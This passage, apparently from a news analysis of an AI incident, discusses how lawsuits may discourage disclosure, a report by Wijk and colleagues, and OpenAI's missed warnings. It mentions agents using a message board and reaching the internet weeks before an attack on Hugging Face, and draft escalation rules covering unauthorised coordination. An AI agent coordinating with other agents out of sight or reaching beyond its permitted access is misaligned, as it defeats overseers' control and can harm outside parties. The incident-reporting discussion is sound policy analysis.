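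Learning also depends on disclosure, which lawsuits can discourage. The facts that OpenAI published about its missed warnings are now useful to the state. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove fault, but they may not give the same protection to a company's account of what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might also deter developers from inviting investigators in. They said this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent if regulators enforced it.

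Earlier warnings would also reduce the harm. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The escalation rules OpenAI was drafting in August would treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to raise the alarm, even if nobody outside the company has noticed a problem.
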